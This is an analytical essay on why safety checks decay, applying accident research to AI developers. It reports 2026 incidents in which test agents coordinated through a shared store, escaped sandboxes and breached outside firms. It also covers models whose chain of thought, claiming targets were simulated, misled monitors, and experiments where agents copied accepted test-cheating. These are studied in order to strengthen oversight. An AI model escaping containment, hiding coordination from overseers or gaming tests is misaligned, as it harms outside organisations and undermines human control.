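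In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published an account of how checks can decay without anyone changing their mind about a risk. Workers try to save effort and managers try to save money, and both pressures push daily practice toward the limit of safe operation, which nobody can see clearly. Rasmussen also noticed that in a system with layered defenses, nothing visible happens when one layer lapses as long as the others hold, so a crew gets no signal that its shortcut matters. Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on what other crews are skipping, which the crew usually doesn't know. Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), put more weight on time, arguing that each small adaptation becomes the ordinary practice against which people judge the next one.

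Minot fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. NASA's managers reviewed the O-ring damage and formally approved flying with it. Crews at Minot hitched up trailers early to save a few minutes, and nobody above wing level had reviewed the habit.

Charles Perrow developed his more pessimistic theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He argued that occasional catastrophes are unavoidable, however good the staff, in systems so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and so tightly coupled that the trouble spreads before anyone can step in. The theory fits Minot poorly, because the error there was simple and people had more than 36 hours to catch it by looking through a window. It may fit AI developers better, because a model that gets out of its sandbox can act on many connected computers before a person has read the first alert.

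High-reliability researchers instead tried to explain how some organizations do dangerous work with few serious accidents. From the 1980s, a group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting small errors and letting junior staff stop the work. The Navy's missile organization, with its single mission and stable structure, looks a lot like the organizations they described.

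The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's view against that of the high-reliability theorists in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found far more close calls than the good public record suggested, and sided mostly with Perrow. In later work he described three ways adding checks can reduce safety. The extra layer can introduce new faults, including ones that disable the other layers. People may take less care because they know someone else is checking. And managers who believe the system has become safer may run it faster or closer to its limits. The second problem seems to have been common at Minot, where staff reportedly trusted the other safeguards to catch a mix-up.

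### The arithmetic of repeated checks

The reliability of repeated checks depends heavily on whether they are independent. If four crews each miss a wrong payload one time in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss it with probability (1/100)⁴, or once in 100 million.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all four crews share a false belief that the load is harmless, and that a crew with this belief skips its check 90% of the time. The probability that all four skip because of this belief is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, which is about 0.0066, or 1 in 150. This makes the protection more than 600,000 times weaker, even though each crew still inspects missiles as well as before when it does check.

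| Arrangement | Chance that every check fails |
|---|---|
| Four unrelated checks | 1 in 100 million |
| Four checks, 1% chance of a shared false belief | About 1 in 150 |
| Five checks, same chance of a shared belief | About 1 in 170 |
| Four checks, same chance, but one crew looks whatever it believes | About 1 in 14,000 |

Adding a fifth crew barely helps, since it will probably share the belief too. Making one of the existing crews immune to the belief cuts the risk about ninetyfold. The convoy crew at Barksdale was immune, but its check came only after the flight.

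The figures are invented, and 1% is much too low for ferry flights from Minot. Everyone expected dummy warheads on every flight, so safety depended almost entirely on the munitions staff sending out the right pylon.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes the same error more generally. Organizations multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and stop worrying. The estimates usually assume that people maintain the equipment and keep following procedures that seem unnecessary, an assumption that drift undermines.

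A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate may be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, so its record was consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA managers put the risk at about one in 100,000. They would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support that number from the flight record alone.

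This bound assumes that every trial is alike. Drift violates that assumption because the earlier successes came from a more careful organization. New AI models also violate it because each is usually more capable than the last. Even if the models were equally capable, a developer that had released 30 of them without a disaster could not use that record to rule out a 10% risk per release.

### How people read a near miss

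Staff could compensate for a thin accident record by learning from near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people do this. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the manager who had a near miss and the one who succeeded, and only the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ratings.

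In a second set of experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure. If company staff react this way, then a correct risk figure in a report will do little to keep them careful after several near misses.

The effect of a near miss seems to depend largely on how people describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people underestimate the danger of the next hazard when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to their abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

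These decisions are hypothetical, and a manager facing real consequences might take more care. ScienceBlog describes some evidence from a real organization, a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. The agency recognized near misses more readily when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of the projects. This supports the nuclear reviewers' belief that senior attention matters, but it is a correlation, and leaders who talk more about safety may also hire different people or allow more time.

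The research applies less well to Minot than it first appears, because the crews apparently had no near misses to misread on the earlier ferry flights. AI developers have many more chances to make the mistake Dillon and Tinsley describe, because they regularly find misbehavior in testing that causes no harm.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

Research on visual search offers a closer parallel to the Minot crews' situation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

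Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people, who searched blurred pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing for a tool. For half of the participants, the share of tools missed rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rare. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their share rose only from 4% to 10%, a rise that could be chance in so small a group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already answered "no" out of habit. If so, a short pause before an irreversible step would catch many errors. Wolfe's group disputes this explanation because forcing people to slow down did not help much in the group's later work.

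Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in the clinic. The settings differed in other ways too, most obviously in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But doctors would probably take more care over what they believe are real patients, so motivation is unlikely to explain the difference.

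Misses seem to become much more common when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

These findings apply to Minot only indirectly, because the markings inside a missile's window are far easier to read than a mammogram, and most of the crews did not look at all. But the general lesson still applies. People search less thoroughly when long experience has led them to expect to find nothing, and training doesn't fix this. Employees of an AI developer who review alerts from automated monitoring are in a similar position if nearly every alert is harmless.

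It is also unclear whether telling people to care more would help. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over this behavior, so reminding themselves that the search is important won't do much. But *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation does make a difference. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes these misses mainly to drifting attention, which motivation might reduce.

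Other remedies have a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including filming the searchers and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Experiments with a second searcher have given mixed results, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a two-person rule.

Planting known targets works better. Becker's team had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and the students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added trials with known targets and showed them where those were. A follow-up experiment suggested that showing the locations mattered less than giving the impression that targets were common. Planting mostly one kind of target did little to help participants find another kind. Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software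 inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of travelers' bags, and managers send screeners for retraining if they miss too many.

Planting has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Even if planting didn't make people more alert, it would still measure how often they miss things, and Evans and colleagues suggest using it as a routine audit.

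### What happens in teams of AI agents

The search experiments test individuals, but the failures at Minot also depended on how several crews divided the work. Researchers cannot run a bomb wing 30 times with a different chain of command each time, but two studies from November 2026 ran this kind of experiment with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers. In the most revealing task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the result showed which one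 the agents had favored.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, software built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent.

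Srinivasan and colleagues favor diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, because each programmer handled only one piece of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The measurement is also open to hindsight bias, a problem accident investigators would recognize. The AI model that labeled the agents' behavior already had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation from the transcripts.

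The attempted fixes are more informative because the experimenters assigned them directly. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked for three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks combined a safety lead with written safety requirements for the system.

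The experiment suggests that a mission owner with authority over the whole system can help, and that a duty to report upward is a weak substitute. The agent acting as safety lead could change any file in the project, whoever had written it, while the generals of Air Force Global Strike Command had to ask other organizations for spare parts and staff. The agent also had no competing duties and no career to think about. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a company would give anyone that authority, or leave it in place for ten years.

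In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how rule-breaking spreads. In 17 experiments, he gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. He instructed them not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents shared a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

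Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

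This resembles normalization of deviance, with the "accepted" label playing the same role as uneventful flights in the shuttle program. Vaid also considers a more mundane explanation, that the record showed agents some working code for a problem they could not otherwise solve. Because the rule was explicit, the agents were also more like the missile officers who shared test answers at Malmstrom than like the crews at Minot.

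The habit was also short-lived. Among agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In large networks of agents, where cheating had spread between neighbors on the first problem, every agent followed the rule on the second. Newcomers in these experiments mostly did not pick up the bad habit, whereas the 1995 nuclear panel had expected turnover to make standards worse.

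Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If two AI models can differ this much, neither is a reliable substitute for a human employee. Both studies apply more directly where a developer uses teams of agents to write or test its own software, because those agents are doing the work of staff.

### Applying the theories to AI developers

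Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) argue that the human organizations are vulnerable as well. They take four mechanisms from the research on Vaughan's idea and look for each in AI companies. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Success creates false assurance, as each uneventful release makes it harder to demand more evidence for the next one. Under what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the ordinary division of labor keeps safety findings from the people who decide. Independent oversight erodes because developers define, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them. Boeing's employees similarly did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

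The evidence for these factors is uneven. Commercial pressure and self-testing are easy to document. The case for structural secrecy relies mainly on researchers who resigned and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. The claim that oversight is eroding is the least convincing, since Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. Oversight that started weak needs to be built up, not restored to an old standard.

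They also chose their three historical cases because each ended in disaster and had a full investigation. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to an accident. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, health care, rail and aviation, so AI developers probably have it too. But airlines are very safe despite it, so finding the mechanisms in a company is little help in judging how close it is to a catastrophe.

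NASA's engineers could measure how far an O-ring had eroded, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behavior is a warning sign at all. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because people can't correct a problem they don't see. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a critic and a company may disagree about whether there was any deviance to normalize. AI developers also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. That could protect them, although warnings from three panels, all on file by the end of 2006, did not protect the Air Force.

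If the diagnosis is right, high-reliability practices are an obvious thing for AI developers to borrow, but the main objection is that they suit work people already understand. Each item on a pilot's checklist tends to record an earlier accident, which is why pilots say that "checklists are written in blood", a phrase Kroll and colleagues quote. Aircraft carriers have decades of such experience, but an AI developer has very little and may write a long checklist that omits the thing that goes wrong. Staff will then learn to treat completing the list as the job. Kroll and colleagues warn of this, describing model audits and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

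Yet they don't think AI is too new for the old lessons. Most of the conditions they find in past disasters, such as constant rush, cultures in which nobody wants bad news, and weak internal controls, have little to do with the technology. They want senior safety officers, rewards for habitual critics, and serious reviews after near misses. Unlike Barkett and colleagues, they focus on systems already in use and dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction. The two groups have very different fears but recommend much the same organizational changes, which is mild evidence for those changes.

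The objection is stronger for some procedures than for others. Whether a sandbox blocks outgoing connections, whether monitoring is switched on, and who must approve a test are questions with definite answers, much like whether a missile contains a warhead. Checklists and independent second checks should work there about as well as they do elsewhere. The objection applies more to judging whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, because nobody yet knows what a complete inspection would include. For that work, a developer can borrow the radiologists' method by training models to have known dangerous abilities, passing them to the evaluation team unannounced, and counting how many the team detects. If the team misses most of them, its evaluations are not working, even if its paperwork is complete.

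## Incident reports from AI developers: what failed and who had been warned

In 2026, AI models from at least three developers broke into outside organizations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. These incidents are the closest parallel to the Minot flight in the history of AI developers, because in most of them the developers wrongly believed that the models could not reach the internet, much as the crews at Minot wrongly believed that their missiles were harmless.

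Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The sandbox then becomes the main protection for outsiders.

### OpenAI: eight weeks of signals

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet but let agents install software from an internal package store, which had internet access. Many agents shared one login to the store. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI describes how agents used the store to leave each other notes, then to reach the internet, and eventually to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

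| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another in the store | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the store | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
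| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response at OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | Continued working inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
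| July 19–20 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect them with Hugging Face |

In late May, one group of staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. On June 27, another group had worked out that agents in a test were using the store as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 did not know about the board and did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

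Those leaders treated the compromise much like any other break-in. Their staff closed the route the agents had used, removed the shared login and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the message board. But the agents still had the same reason to look for a way out. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Someone who knew about the earlier messages might have asked why the agents were seeking help and whether they would do so again after the restart.

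The alert on June 27 reached people who could at least recommend stopping the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons for letting it continue. Perhaps scanning a network looked unremarkable in a hacking test, where staff expect nearly every alert to have an innocent explanation. The radiologists who missed rare cancers had a similar problem, although these responders noticed the activity and then misjudged it.

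OpenAI described the early signals slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that staff had enough information to act. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report's findings the same way.

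OpenAI's executives may have been warned earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a *New York Times* account of two employees who emailed executives because they were concerned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

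*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, reports OpenAI's spokesperson as responding that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The *Times* reporters had seen the messages, so the warning seems well supported. It is harder to judge from a few quoted lines how specific the warning was or what else the executives considered.

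If the account is right, the employees had identified a safeguard that would probably have helped. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, coding agents inside the company and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor these tests that way. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat generous, because the company had expanded the system by then and knew what behavior to look for.

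### The pause and the repairs

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents stole more credentials and took control of the machine running their sandbox. OpenAI had people investigating that day, so the delay came from the time they needed to understand the activity and shut it down.

The new rules would shorten that interval. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now the burden of proof would fall on those who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

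OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development.

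The pause is some evidence against a general decline in OpenAI's safety practice, because the company appears to have kept a written commitment even though doing so set it back. It would be stronger evidence if Astra had reached the threshold when OpenAI was not already under pressure to slow down.

Apart from reconnecting existing teams, OpenAI's repairs mostly create something new rather than restore an old practice. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools. It is writing rules on which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is also building a tool to halt every test of a given type at once. At Minot, by contrast, many of the safeguards investigators wanted had existed under SAC.

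### Anthropic and Meta: a test environment left open

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, its model Claude had attacked real organizations from a test environment built by an outside firm, Irregular.

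Claude's test instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew it was open. The models mostly used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and none needed to break out of the sandbox. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

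No one had warned Anthropic about the open connection, as far as its reports show. The company could have discovered it by checking the connection before a test or watching the tests as they ran. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to notice it. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

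The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 runs in which staff thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, staff found a set of runs that the search had overlooked. One contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out and found no other case of similar severity.

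The January case shows that the fault had affected at least some tests for about half a year. It also shows that investigators can repeat the mistake they are investigating. A wrong belief about internet access had caused the problem, yet Anthropic first searched where it believed access was possible.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis between July and September. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the model behave as intended). Claude had kept writing in its chain of thought that the targets were simulated, and the company took this largely at face value. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when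 the evidence was unambiguous.

When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. The model's claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor. The crews at Minot who trusted their paperwork made much the same mistake. Anthropic found that its newer blocking monitors caught the behavior.

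In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside firms. Staff watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

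Under its new rules, Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and tell the model which systems are off limits. It asks them to monitor each run and end it if the model goes beyond those limits. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks suspected escape attempts before they take effect. Checking the sandbox before every run would have exposed the fault at Irregular with little effort.

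Meta had the same problem with the same supplier, Irregular. A spokesperson confirmed on August 5 that a configuration error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the internal systems of the company it hacked, according to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular said this was exactly the fault Anthropic had already disclosed (Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*).

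Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with questions about the company's containment and monitoring, and about how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. The public accounts are too brief to show whether anyone at Meta had raised these questions beforehand.

Both companies used Irregular's environment, so their failures are weaker evidence of an industry-wide decline than two unrelated failures would be. But the companies shared a weakness, since each could assume that a specialist firm had checked the connection.

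By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking ability, as was the institute's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the access was intentional, even a perfect configuration check would have approved it. The institute has since ended the practice.

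Other cases are known. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of those may have been much less serious, so the total is weak evidence of how often a model breaks into an outside organization.

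### Training errors that exposed the chain of thought

Developers made a less dramatic mistake more often in training. During reinforcement learning, a grader decides how much reward the model earns. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to hide the model's chain of thought from the grader. If a model loses reward for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing it, which would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

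Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the chain of thought away from graders. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to graders in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end. A separate error exposed it in about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

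The repetition is more worrying than any single error. Anthropic had found the smaller fault in Opus 4.6 but missed the much larger one affecting the same model. Redwood Research, an outside group, speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them kept the chain of thought hidden. If so, this was a small-scale case of a mission without an owner.

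Anthropic says it expanded its checks on training environments with each generation of models, from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment. But by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and the system was "under strain". Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the problems that automated monitors had flagged. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review.

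Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the error of accidentally grading a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect the error, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made it too. The error had gone unnoticed because nobody had run this kind of scan before. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

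The harm was probably small. Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI that the error was unlikely to have made its models much harder to monitor, though it estimated perhaps a 3% chance that a model had learned to leave out rare but worrying thoughts. It also noted that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its safety case, so these errors may not reflect how carefully the company handles more important safeguards.

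### What an audit of 100 samples would find

How blameworthy the errors are depends partly on how hard they were to detect. If a fraction p of episodes contain an error, the probability that a random sample of 100 includes at least one such episode is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 99.98% | 36 |
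| 1.5% (OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

An auditor who looked at 100 random episodes would miss the larger error only about once in 4,000 audits. Even an auditor who recognized an exposed chain of thought only half the time would find the error in 98% of audits. To find it, the auditor would have to examine exactly what the grader received and know that the chain of thought should not be there. Redwood Research estimates that staff could have noticed the fault in a few hours and could have built a fairly reliable check for new environments in a couple of person-weeks.

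The same audit would catch the smaller error only about one time in 100, so finding it reflects well on Anthropic, if anything. Random sampling works poorly for errors this rare, and an auditor can do better by sampling where an error would matter most. For example, if all the affected episodes fell in the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of that portion, and 100 samples from it would find at least one 63% of the time. An auditor can also use software to change only the chain of thought in an episode and check whether the grade changes. If it does, the grader probably has access to the chain of thought.

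The calculation weakens the defense that modern training is too complicated to check. That defense is reasonable for the smaller error but not for the larger one, which affected three models. The calculation does not show that Anthropic had once run such an audit and stopped.

### Applying the four tests

| Test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The open environment at Irregular | Exposed chains of thought |
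|---|---|---|---|
| Practice departs from the written rule | Not shown | Yes, in effect: the test instructions said there was no internet access | Yes, by accident, where the developer had meant to hide them |
| Senior attention has moved elsewhere | Suggested by the employees' account | Not shown; Anthropic's security effort overlooked outside tests | Not shown |
| Checks fail to notice | Partly: alerts worked, but monitors were not running | Yes, on some tests from January to July | Yes, across several models |
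| Warnings reach nobody who can act | Partly: late-May observations did not reach the leaders of the July response | No earlier warning known | Partly: finding one error did not lead staff to the other |

The employees' emails to OpenAI's executives do not meet the fourth test. If the *Times* account is accurate, people with authority received the warning and decided to proceed, so better escalation channels would not have changed the decision.

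In every case, a check failed or was missing, which could mean that safety practices had declined or that they were never strong. The best explanation for most of the failures is that the developers had not yet built the procedures they needed. OpenAI had no clear rule on who should stop a test when agents behaved strangely, and Anthropic did not require anyone to verify an outside firm's sandbox before each run. Neither company has described doing these things better in the past.

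OpenAI's agents found flaws in the package store that its maker did not know about, and more than a thousand agents that should have been isolated from one another cooperated. Few people would have planned for this in April, and the models may have improved faster than any reasonable company could have prepared for. That excuse is much weaker after May 26, when staff had seen both the messages and the internet access, and weaker still after July 5.

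This explanation fits Anthropic and Meta less well. Their models went through an open connection, a fault that more capable models made more dangerous, but checking the connection would have been just as easy with weaker models. Growth in the amount of work explains the training errors better than growth in the models' abilities.

Drift is most plausible in Anthropic's review of training environments. In spring 2026, a procedure that had kept up with earlier models fell behind as production increased, and reviewers dismissed some valid alarms. Anthropic gives no figures for how many flawed environments earlier reviews had let through, so the size of the decline is unknown. But it did notice the problem and stop changes for a month, and in February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. People who had come to accept such problems as normal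 would probably not have done either.

OpenAI's decisions in June and July look more like normalization of deviance. Agents had repeatedly broken out of their limits without causing a known disaster, and the tests continued. But unlike NASA's engineers and managers, who discussed the damaged seals together for several years before the *Challenger* disaster, OpenAI's leaders apparently lacked some of the main facts. There is no public evidence that the responders on June 27 knew what the other team had seen in May, so they may have made a new mistake rather than accepted a known problem.

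### How disclosure differs from the nuclear record

AI developers have published some kinds of information that the Air Force kept secret or never had. Within about six weeks of the breach, OpenAI released a timeline that gave its agents' actions to the minute. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and publicly withdrew part of its first explanation.

Stored transcripts also let a developer count failures that caused no visible harm. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records for other intrusions, while the Air Force could not find out how many crews had skipped their checks on earlier ferry flights. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which was an undercount. If developers keep such records and search them the same way each year, they could eventually measure whether their procedures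 are getting worse.

Some disclosures were more voluntary than others. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and Meta confirmed its case after a press report. Anthropic disclosed incidents that the victims it contacted had not detected, although OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search for them.

A company that discloses more also looks worse than a rival that searches less, so the number of published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. The companies still choose most of what outsiders see. Officials outside the Air Force appointed several of the panels that examined its leaders, whereas OpenAI wrote its own account of how its staff had handled the warnings. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response (METR, *Brief independent investigation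 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Public knowledge of who received which warning therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and from two employees who spoke anonymously.

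## Company records and staff accounts: where AI developers' attention goes

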